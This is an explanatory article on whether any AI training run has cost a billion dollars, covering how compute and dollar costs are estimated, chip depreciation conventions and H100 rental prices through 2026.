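# Has any single AI training run cost a billion dollars?

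## What is a training run, and what counts as its cost?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model a little at a time until it does well on the material its developer has chosen. Training costs the most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and a few others) almost never publish the cost.

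No developer has confirmed a training run that cost a billion dollars. Documented estimates are in the hundreds of millions, but the largest models of 2026 could be exceptions, because outsiders have little information about them. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg charts the costliest run to date using the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In July 2026 the highest cost on the chart was still in the hundreds of millions, though the database has cost figures for only some models.

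The answer is uncertain partly because facts are missing and partly because the question is ambiguous. Figures for "the cost of training" the same model can differ by a factor of twenty, and it is often unclear where a "single run" starts and stops.

### How developers make a frontier model

Researchers start by training many small models to find out which data, designs and settings are worth using at full scale. Sometimes they follow these with larger trial runs, called "derisking runs". Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also count among the early costs the synthetic data that existing models generate to train a new one, and whole models that are never released.

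The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey published in February 2026, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

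After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to turn the model into an assistant. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. "Post-training" refers to RL and the other methods developers use after pretraining, such as further training on hand-picked examples.

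Cost estimates could once leave out RL with little error because it added little to the total, but they no longer can. Stephanie Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that, when xAI launched Grok 4, the company said it had used ten times as much computing power on RL as it had for Grok 3. The Safety Report likewise finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model, and less from size alone.

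After RL, the developer tests the model, adds filters and other software around it, and releases it. Running the model for customers also costs a great deal, but is a separate expense. The final training run is the training that produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts.

### Chips, hours and operations

The amount of training a model receives is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total over the whole run. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOPs in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report, but strong models can need less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year stayed below 10^26, as the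 Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*.

The cost of a given number of operations depends on how fast the chips work. Nvidia's H100, which most estimates use as their reference chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In training it performs far fewer, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume less for RL, where the chips must also generate the model's attempts.

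An H100-hour is one H100 in use for one hour. At one-third utilisation, that provides roughly 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 84 million H100-hours, or five weeks on 100,000 chips. If utilisation halves, the same run takes ten weeks and costs twice as much. RL usually has lower utilisation than pretraining, so it usually costs more per FLOP, and a total in FLOP understates its cost.

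In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing expenses, Epoch AI assumes a general market rent of about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, a billion dollars buys 500 million H100-hours, enough to run 100,000 chips for about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, but the estimate is quite uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague.

Most of this money goes on equipment. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs. On average, 44 per cent went on the AI chips, 29 per cent on the rest of the servers, 17 per cent on the network that links the servers and about 9 per cent on electricity. The breakdown leaves out the data-centre building and the people who run it.

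### Four meanings of "the cost of training"

The narrowest measure of cost counts only the compute for the final training run, and there are two common ways to price it. The rental-price cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the market price of renting a chip for an hour. The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the chips lost in value during the run, plus the cost of electricity. Similarly, renting a car for two weeks usually costs more than an owner would spend on fuel and lose in the car's value over the same period.

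Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average. Their summary for general readers, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), explains that rental prices overstate the cost of many frontier models because the developers often own their chips. The gap varies, though, and for Grok 4, Epoch AI arrived at $490 million by both methods.

Development cost is everything a developer spends to produce one model, including experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Readers often mistake the cost of a single training run for this larger total. Many did so with the $5.6 million reported for DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gave that figure as the cost of the official training run at rental prices, and explicitly excluded the earlier research.

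Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Staff pay, including shares in the company, then makes up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost for the four models they examined. Denain and Wu compared final runs with all research and development computing at three companies, and found that final runs made up about 10 per cent at OpenAI, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax (the last two are smaller Chinese developers). That gap looks much larger, but their comparison includes basic research and models that were never released, and much of this work could not be assigned to a particular product. The multiplier of 1.2 to 4 is closer to what "development cost" means for one model, though it rests largely on evidence from models of 2020 to 2022, such as GPT-3.

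The cluster purchase price is what all the chips, servers and networking cost to buy. A cluster can be used for other work after a run ends, so its price is typically ten to a hundred times the amortised cost of any one run. This makes it a poor measure of what one model cost, though it is useful for estimating how much capital a newcomer would need.

Cash paid, finally, is the money that leaves the developer's accounts. A developer that owns its chips paid for them earlier and may spend little beyond electricity and upkeep during the run, while one that rents pays a cloud company on agreed terms. Accounting can also shift the sum from one year to another. Reports on OpenAI's finances for 2024 included $1 billion of research compute that the company was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that the schedule was two years and so counted $2 billion for 2024.

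GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, illustrates how much these sums differ. The dollar figures below come from Cottier and colleagues.

| Sum | What it includes | Size for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised | The run's share of the hardware price, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Final run, rental price | Chip-hours at the market rent | Perhaps twice as much, going by the average for other models |
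| Development cost | Experiments, failed runs, data and staff as well | $90 million for hardware alone, well over $100 million with staff |
| Cluster purchase price | All the chips, servers and networking | $800 million |
| Cash paid | Whatever the contracts required | Unknown |

Whether a training run has cost a billion dollars depends on which cost is counted. The cluster purchase price was already close to that mark in 2023, but GPT-4's amortised cost would have had to be 25 times as high to reach it.

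The question is ordinarily about the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu observe that people often mean this when they discuss the cost of training a frontier model. It is the only one of the four sums that covers only a run, and it is much smaller than the spending that makes the news. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, but that money also paid for serving customers and for every experiment the company ran.

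### Where one run ends and another begins

Developers often make several products from one base model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its "o-series" of reasoning models, including o1 and an early version of o3, on GPT-4o and its smaller sibling, with additional training equal to between 1 and 30 per cent of the base model's compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports measurements that fit this. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, yet o3 had a capability score of 149 against GPT-4o's 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If the pretraining cost is assigned to GPT-4o alone, o3 was cheap, but if it is assigned to both models, adding their costs together counts the most expensive part twice.

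Pretraining can also stop and resume months later. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a February 2026 paper on whether governments should train their own models, MiniMax made MiniMax-M1 by continuing the pretraining of an earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and then running RL for three weeks on 512 chips. The only price listed for the model, $0.53 million, is for the RL. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably also continuing the pretraining of existing models. This is a guess based on loss curves the two companies have published. If it is right, a model's total cost could reach a billion dollars without any one stretch of training costing that much, for example if $600 million were spent before its first release and $500 million before its second.

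Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", raises a different difficulty. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the expense. Suppose a company spends $900 million on a teacher that it never sells and $200 million on the student that it does. The released model's run cost $200 million, but the model could not have existed without the other $900 million, and customers would have no way of knowing that.

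Epoch AI counts only the training that directly produced the released version of a model, so discarded training is a development cost. If engineers find a serious fault after two months, throw the model away and spend three months training a new one, only the three months count toward the final run. If they instead go back to a saved copy from the sixth week, those first six weeks count too, even though the chips did the same work in them in both cases.

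From here on, a training run means pretraining plus RL for one released model, and its cost means compute only, either at rental prices or amortised. A run includes all the pretraining behind the model, even if that pretraining took place in several stretches or is shared with another product. In a total for several models, shared pretraining counts once, as it does in Denain and Wu. Teacher models and abandoned attempts count as development cost. Any estimates of development cost, cluster purchase price or cash paid appear beside the main figure, labelled as such.

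## How do outsiders estimate what a run cost?

Outsiders usually estimate how many operations the training took, convert that number into chip-hours, and then price the chip-hours. If a company announces that it used 100,000 H100s for three months, they can calculate the chip-hours directly and skip the operation count. Developers of most recent frontier models have made no such announcement, so outsiders have to start from whatever is public, such as the model's size, a remark about the cluster, or the model's test scores.

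### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two standard ways to count training compute. They are meant for developers, who need the figure to find out which rules of the EU's AI Act apply to them, but outsiders use the same formulas. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of data:

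C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts this backward pass at about twice the work of the forward one, because each layer needs two calculations of about the same size as the original, one for its own parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. That adds four operations, for a total of six. In one worked example, the European Commission multiplies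 6 by a small language model's 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens to get about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

"Mixture-of-experts" models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. For these models, P in the formula should include only the parameters that are active for a token. Using the full parameter count will overstate the compute, sometimes by a lot.

This method also fits reinforcement learning (RL) badly. Generating attempts takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training may use only some of those attempts to adjust the model. An outsider would need to know how many attempts there were and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, noted that of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed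 information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

The other standard method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation. In the Commission's example, a model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

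Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of such estimates. According to its documentation, *Estimation*, it prefers the parameter method where there is enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. When a developer hasn't published the details needed for either method, Epoch AI sometimes uses test scores instead. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. This assumes that the unknown model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the others did. Better data or heavier use of RL can raise scores without a matching rise in compute, so Epoch AI tries to compare only models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used comparison models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

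Epoch AI also grades its estimates. With 90 per cent confidence, the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The European Commission expects developers, who can look up their own records, to get within 30 per cent.

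### From operations to chip-hours

If the estimator has a FLOP total but no record of the hardware, the next step is to divide:

T = C / (3,600 × H × U)

T is the number of chip-hours, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, for example, takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 84 million at one-third.

Utilisation is the weak point in these estimates. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical for large runs, but lists 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

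The peak speed also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. The usual H100 figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, and the peak is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers, a format called FP8. The European Commission and Epoch AI count every operation equally whatever the format, so an estimator can't tell from a FLOP total alone how long the chips needed. An estimator who assumes 16-bit arithmetic for a run that used FP8 could overstate the chip-hours by up to a factor of two.

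### From chip-hours to dollars

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues gives the fullest account of both dollar methods. They began with 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database and narrowed them to the 276 that had compute estimates and appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they picked the models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. That left 45 models in the first version of the paper and 41 in the revised version, which excludes fine-tuned versions of models already on the list. They also collected 142 historical prices for 24 types of chip, including 90 rental prices and 52 purchase prices.

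The rental-price method is a single multiplication:

Cost = R × T

R is the rent for one chip-hour, which already includes electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit. R is hard to choose. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the cloud company its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and took the price closest to the date when the developer would have obtained the chips. By default they used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs, because they found from cloud companies' quotes that large customers can pay much less than the list price.

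Researchers estimating the cost of smaller experiments use other prices. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's published price of $14.208 an hour for Nvidia's B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100. *PocketRL* (2026) averages quotes from four rental services. For one of them, it uses the median offer so that a few unusually cheap listings do not pull the average down. Neither method is a good guide to what a company pays when it rents tens of thousands of chips for years.

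The amortised method follows the hardware from its purchase to the end of the run. It starts with A, the purchase cost per chip including its share of the surrounding equipment:

A = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server. Cottier and colleagues got it by comparing the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server with the price of eight bare chips, for three generations of chip. The factor of 1.23 covers the network between servers, which they estimate at 19 per cent of the whole cluster's cost (1 divided by 0.81 is 1.23).

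By the time training starts, the chips have already lost some of their value, because newer ones offer more performance for the same money. The value of one chip at the start of the run is:

V = A / exp(a × r × ln 10)

Here a is the number of years since the chip became available and r is the rate of depreciation. Cottier and colleagues set r at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which chips' performance per dollar had been improving. At that rate a chip is worth about 72 per cent of its purchase cost after one year and 52 per cent after two.

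The run is then charged for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

Hardware cost ≈ V × (T / 8,760) × r × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, so T / 8,760 is the number of chip-years. The value of r × ln 10 is about 0.32. The loss strictly follows a curve, but the study uses a straight line because chip-hours are easier to find than the exact length of a run, and the difference is small for runs of a few months.

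Electricity comes on top:

Energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average load × building overhead × T

The rated power, in kilowatts, covers the chip and its share of the server. Nvidia chips draw about 75 per cent of it on average during training, by the study's estimate. The building overhead, which accounts for cooling and power distribution, is 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for others. The method leaves out the data-centre building and the interest on loans to buy the chips, so it probably understates the full cost of ownership somewhat.

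### One run priced both ways

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. It paid $30,000 for each chip, Epoch AI's price for an H100 in 2023, and starts training one year after the chip became available. Electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and renting an H100 would cost $2 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100,000 chips × 100 days × 24 hours | 240 million |
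| **Rental-price cost** | 240 million × $2 | **$480 million** |
| Purchase cost per chip | $30,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 | about $60,500 |
| Value per chip at the start | $60,500 × 0.72 | about $43,800 |
| Value lost during the run | $43,800 × 27,400 chip-years × 0.32 | about $387 million |
| Electricity | 240 million hours × 1.2 kWh × $0.10 | about $29 million |
| **Amortised cost** | $387 million + $29 million | **about $416 million** |

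The whole cluster cost about $6 billion to buy and was worth about $4.4 billion when training began. It lost just under 9 per cent of that value over the 100 days.

The amortised cost is $1.73 per chip-hour, only slightly below the rent. In the Cottier study, the rental-price cost averaged twice the amortised cost, which here would require a rent of nearly $3.50. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, where the two methods agreed, used rents of $1.90 to $2.20.

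The age of the chips strongly affects the hardware cost. If the developer ran the same training on the same cluster a year later, that cost would fall to about $280 million. The rental-price method gives a lower figure for the later run only if market rents have fallen.

### Google's chips

Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. When Cottier and colleagues did their study, Google rented TPUs to cloud customers but had never sold them, so there was no purchase price to put into the formula. Instead, they made a low guess and a high one. The low guess is the manufacturing cost, which they scaled from an estimate for Nvidia's H100. It leaves out design costs, among other things. The high guess is what Google would have paid for Nvidia chips of the same performance, which includes Nvidia's profit.

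For the TPU v4, the chip behind Gemini Ultra, the guesses were about $2,200 and $12,100. The study uses their geometric mean (the square root of their product), about $5,200. The estimates for the other TPU generations were also around $5,000.

This is one reason why Google's models look cheap in the study. The age of the TPU v4 is another: Cottier and colleagues note that their formula had written off more than half of the chip's value before Gemini Ultra's training began. Both choices are defensible for estimating what the run cost Google, but they make a comparison with OpenAI awkward because OpenAI's costs include a chip supplier's profit and Google's mostly do not.

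### How accurate the method is, and how fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by varying all the inputs at once in a simulation. For a model trained on Nvidia-style chips, the true amortised cost has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate. For TPUs the range is 0.2 to 5 times.

The study's estimates could be checked against other cost evidence for only two models, both from 2022. BLOOM, an open model by an international group of researchers, had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used about 37 per cent of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of roughly $1.2 million. The study's estimates were $0.8 million amortised and $2 million at rental prices. The engineers of Meta's OPT-175B wrote in their logbook that the cluster cost $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million over the run, against estimates of $0.7 million amortised and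 $1.5 million at rental prices. These are reasonable results, but a run of $2 million on rented chips is a weak test of a method for runs that cost several hundred times as much.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual costs, because an error that affects every model by the same factor doesn't change it. From 2016, amortised costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and rental-price costs by a factor of 2.5. Excluding models trained on TPUs, the amortised figure is about 3. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" extends the 2.4 trend from GPT-4 and projects a billion-dollar run by about the start of 2027.

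Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of growth in training costs to 3.5 times a year in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard it updated on 5 November 2026. The dashboard also shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5 times a year since 2020 and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing compute growth by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 3.4, which is roughly consistent with the cost figure. However, another Epoch AI page, with a table of costs that now runs to Grok 4 in July 2025, still gives 2.4 times a year. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since the older trend starts in 2016 and includes game-playing and image systems. After three years, projected costs are 14 times as high at the slower rate and 43 times as high at the faster one.

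Chips have also been improving faster than Cottier and colleagues assumed when calculating depreciation. They used 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, while the dashboard's figure is 0.17. Using the higher figure would raise their cost estimates only slightly, since the average rose by 10 per cent when they tried 0.18.

### How much compute a billion dollars buys

The same formulas work in reverse. Each second, an H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP, so the 500 million H100-hours that a billion dollars buys at $2 an hour come to:

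500 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

The invented run above would come to about half of this, or 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to pretrain a model with a trillion active parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The amount of computing a billion dollars buys depends on the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200, which followed the H100, offers 1.76 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. This is a rough guide to costs on newer chips. The table is based on the assumption that the cost of using the chips for a given amount of computing falls in proportion.

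| Hardware and arithmetic | Utilisation | Compute for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100, FP8 | 40% | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| GB200, 16-bit | 40% | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| GB200, FP8 | 40% | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

The FP8 rows are upper limits. Developers usually keep some of the calculation in 16-bit or longer formats to avoid rounding errors, and FP8 doubles the speed of the arithmetic but not of the network between the chips. Utilisation therefore tends to fall when measured against the higher peak.

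Epoch AI's comparison also puts the newer GB300 at 2.33 times the H100, but that seems to reflect its speed with 4-bit numbers, and the advantage at 16 bits would be smaller. It puts Google's TPU v6e at 5.88 times the H100, largely because, as in the Cottier study, Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit.

A FLOP total alone is a poor test of whether a run cost a billion dollars. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost about $1.4 billion on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic but could cost as little as $400 million on GB200s with FP8.

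### Which inputs matter most

Electricity has little effect on the estimate. It makes up 7 per cent of the invented run's amortised cost, so doubling its price would add less than $30 million. Utilisation matters more, but only in estimates that start from FLOP, where assuming 30 per cent instead of 50 raises the estimated cost by two-thirds.

Chip prices are a larger problem. Cottier and colleagues considered their purchase prices accurate to within a factor of 2 for Nvidia-style chips and a factor of 4 for TPUs. They put the uncertainty in chip-hours at a factor of 3 for models up to 2023, when developers disclosed more about their training. For a recent model with no published size, data or hardware, the training compute may be known only to within Epoch AI's factor of 10 or 31, a larger uncertainty than any other in the calculation.

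The error range from the Cottier study puts the true cost of a run with a central estimate of $416 million between about $125 million and $1.7 billion, so an estimate in the hundreds of millions does not rule out a billion-dollar run. Most of that uncertainty would disappear if the developer published the number and type of chips it used and how many days it used them.

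## How much does the answer depend on how chips are priced and written off?

The hypothetical run of 100 days on 100,000 H100s would cost $416 million with chip costs amortised, or $480 million at rental prices. Under other accounting rules, the same run would cost from about $300 million to well over $1 billion.

### The same run under different rules

The amortised figure follows the fall in the chips' market value. Companies' published accounts usually rely on a simpler rule, straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the years the company expects to use the equipment:

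Hardware cost = A × (T / 8,760) / n

A is again the purchase cost per chip (about $60,500), T is the number of chip-hours, and n is the write-off period in years. The age of the chips makes no difference until the period ends. After that, the hardware adds nothing to the calculated cost, so a cluster written off over six years could train a model in its seventh year for little more than the cost of electricity.

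Neither rule charges the run for time when the chips are idle between jobs. To charge a cluster's whole cost to the work it does, an owner has to divide the hardware cost by the share of time the chips are in use. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide to the price of a 72-chip rack from the venture capital firm Wing, works through examples with the chips in use 60, 80 and 90 per cent of the time.

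Both figures also exclude buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates that everything in a data centre apart from the computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs at least 150 megawatts, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, which implies about $2.1 billion for this one. Epoch AI converts this to a yearly charge by multiplying it by 0.13, which covers the ageing of the building and the return that investors expect. The charge for 100 days is about $75 million.

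Investors also expect a return on the money spent on the chips. The cluster was worth $4.4 billion when training began, so an illustrative return of 10 per cent a year adds $120 million to the cost of the run.

The table starts from the amortised figure and changes one convention at a time.

| Convention | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Market-value decline, as before | $416 million |
| Straight-line over two years | $858 million |
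| Straight-line over three years | $581 million |
| Straight-line over four years | $443 million |
| Straight-line over six years | $305 million |
| Charge for idle time, chips in use 80% of the time | $513 million |
| Charge for idle time, chips in use 60% of the time | $674 million |
| Include buildings and power equipment | $491 million |
| Include the cost of capital for the chips | $536 million |

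None of these changes alone takes the run past a billion dollars, but some combinations do. To combine straight-line write-off with a cost of capital, an accountant can use the standard formula for repaying a loan in equal instalments:

k = i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Here i is the yearly cost of capital and k is the share of the purchase price that the owner must recover each year. When i is 10 per cent, k is 0.58 for a two-year life, 0.40 for three years, 0.32 for four and 0.23 for six. The last three columns of the next table include buildings and the cost of capital. Results above a billion dollars are in bold.

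| Write-off | Chips and electricity only | With buildings and capital | Same, chips in use 80% of the time | Same, chips in use 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $858 million | **$1,059 million** | **$1,316 million** | **$1,746 million** |
| Three years | $581 million | $770 million | $956 million | **$1,265 million** |
| Four years | $443 million | $627 million | $776 million | **$1,025 million** |
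| Six years | $305 million | $484 million | $598 million | $788 million |
| Market-value decline | $416 million | $611 million | $756 million | $999 million |

If the chips are written off over two years, adding the costs of buildings and capital is enough to take the run past $1 billion. Over three or four years, the chips would also have to sit idle for much of the time, and over six years no combination in the table reaches $1 billion. It is hard to imagine chips sitting idle two-fifths of the time at a large lab in 2026, when customers were struggling to rent any.

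Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks, close to the six-year value here. Applying that factor and Epoch AI's charge for buildings to this run gives about $500 million. In the same model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

All these figures depend on the purchase cost of $60,500 per chip, and large buyers may pay much less. SemiAnalysis puts the full capital cost of an eight-chip H100 server, including storage and networking, at $250,000 for a typical large cloud company. At that price, $31,250 per chip, the amortised cost of the run would fall to about $229 million and the six-year figure to $171 million. Even the highest-cost combination in the table would fall to $976 million. The two purchase costs are from different dates, and buyers may have paid more in 2023, but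 the purchase cost affects the result about as much as the choice between a three-year and a six-year life.

### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Between 2022 and 2024, large cloud companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, lengthened the assumed service lives of their servers from four years to five or six. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, points out that the change covered whole fleets, in which many servers still ran mostly on ordinary processors. The companies later applied the same lives to a growing number of GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100). She faults them more for keeping the policy as the fleet changed than for extending the lives of GPUs.

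In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta extended the estimate for most of its own to five and a half. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's 2025 annual report attribute the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The change lowered Amazon's net income by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. At the end of that year, Amazon's estimates ranged from five to six years.

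The dispute became public in November 2025, when Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, accused the cloud companies of inflating their profits. He argued that Nvidia's chips are economically useful for only two to three years, and that the companies' longer schedules would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Nvidia disputed this in a memo to Wall Street analysts. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, also defended the longer schedules, pointing to its five-year customer contracts and to resale values of 95 per cent for older chips, including the H100 (Duprey, 2026, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*). Burry responded to the claim that old chips are still fully booked by saying that chips can be in use without being profitable. In remarks carried by Webull, he compared old chips to the old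 planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush, which earn very little.

Usvyatsky explains that under American accounting rules, depreciation spreads a cost over time and is not meant to track resale value. The rules leave each company to estimate how long it will benefit from its own equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different useful lives for the same chip. A lab that trains models around the clock may wear out its chips faster than a company that only runs finished models. Usvyatsky expects companies that use six-year lives to follow Amazon in cutting them to five, but rejects the idea that six years is fraudulent.

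Evidence from the rental market has so far fit the cloud companies' view better than Burry's. In an early article on the economics of renting out H100s, SemiAnalysis called CoreWeave's claim that chips could last eight years "utter nonsense", but by 2026 SemiAnalysis had become more favourable to long lives. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028, and argues that rising rents extend a chip's economic life. These renewals are hard to reconcile with a two-year life for the H100. A six-year life remains unproven, since the chip came out in September 2022 and a shortage was holding up its price.

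The invented run would cost $581 million to $858 million if its chips were written off over Burry's two to three years, and $305 million to $360 million over the cloud companies' five to six. Critics who think AI companies overstate their profits by writing off chips too slowly must therefore also accept that training runs cost more.

### H100 rents since 2023

When the H100 was new, around 2023, the best rental deals were about $2 an hour and some customers paid more than $3, according to SemiAnalysis. Most people in the market expected rents to fall steeply once Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, became widely available. Rents did fall for a time, and SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025.

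The price then rose, passing $2 by late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 in March, almost 40 per cent above the low. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. Supply was also tight. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Rents for newer chips rose faster. According to Tom Tunguz, a venture capitalist, the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

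Another series of H100 rental prices, from the data company Ornn, peaked at $2.94 on 25 May 2026. It then fell by 3 to 9 per cent, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

Rental prices in autumn 2026 varied widely with the kind of offer. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey last updated in October 2026, lists advertised rates from $1.49 to $6.98. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $1.60 in November 2026, up from $1.35 in October 2024, for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023. The group includes the H100 but also cheaper models such as the A100, so the median probably understates the price of an H100.

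The table prices the run's 240 million chip-hours at each of these rents.

| Date | Rent per hour | Kind of price | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | $2 to $3 | Best deals to expensive ones | $480 million to $720 million |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | $408 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | $564 million |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94 | Ornn's peak | $706 million |
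| October 2026 | $5.97 | Amazon, prepaid | $1,433 million |
| November 2026 | $1.60 | Median advertised price, H100 and similar chips | $384 million |

The run would cost a billion dollars if each H100 rented for $4.17 an hour. The H100 contract prices in these sources are all far lower, though Amazon's advertised price is well above $4.17.

Advertised prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. SemiAnalysis notes that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Providers tend to leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, then change them abruptly after the contract market has moved.

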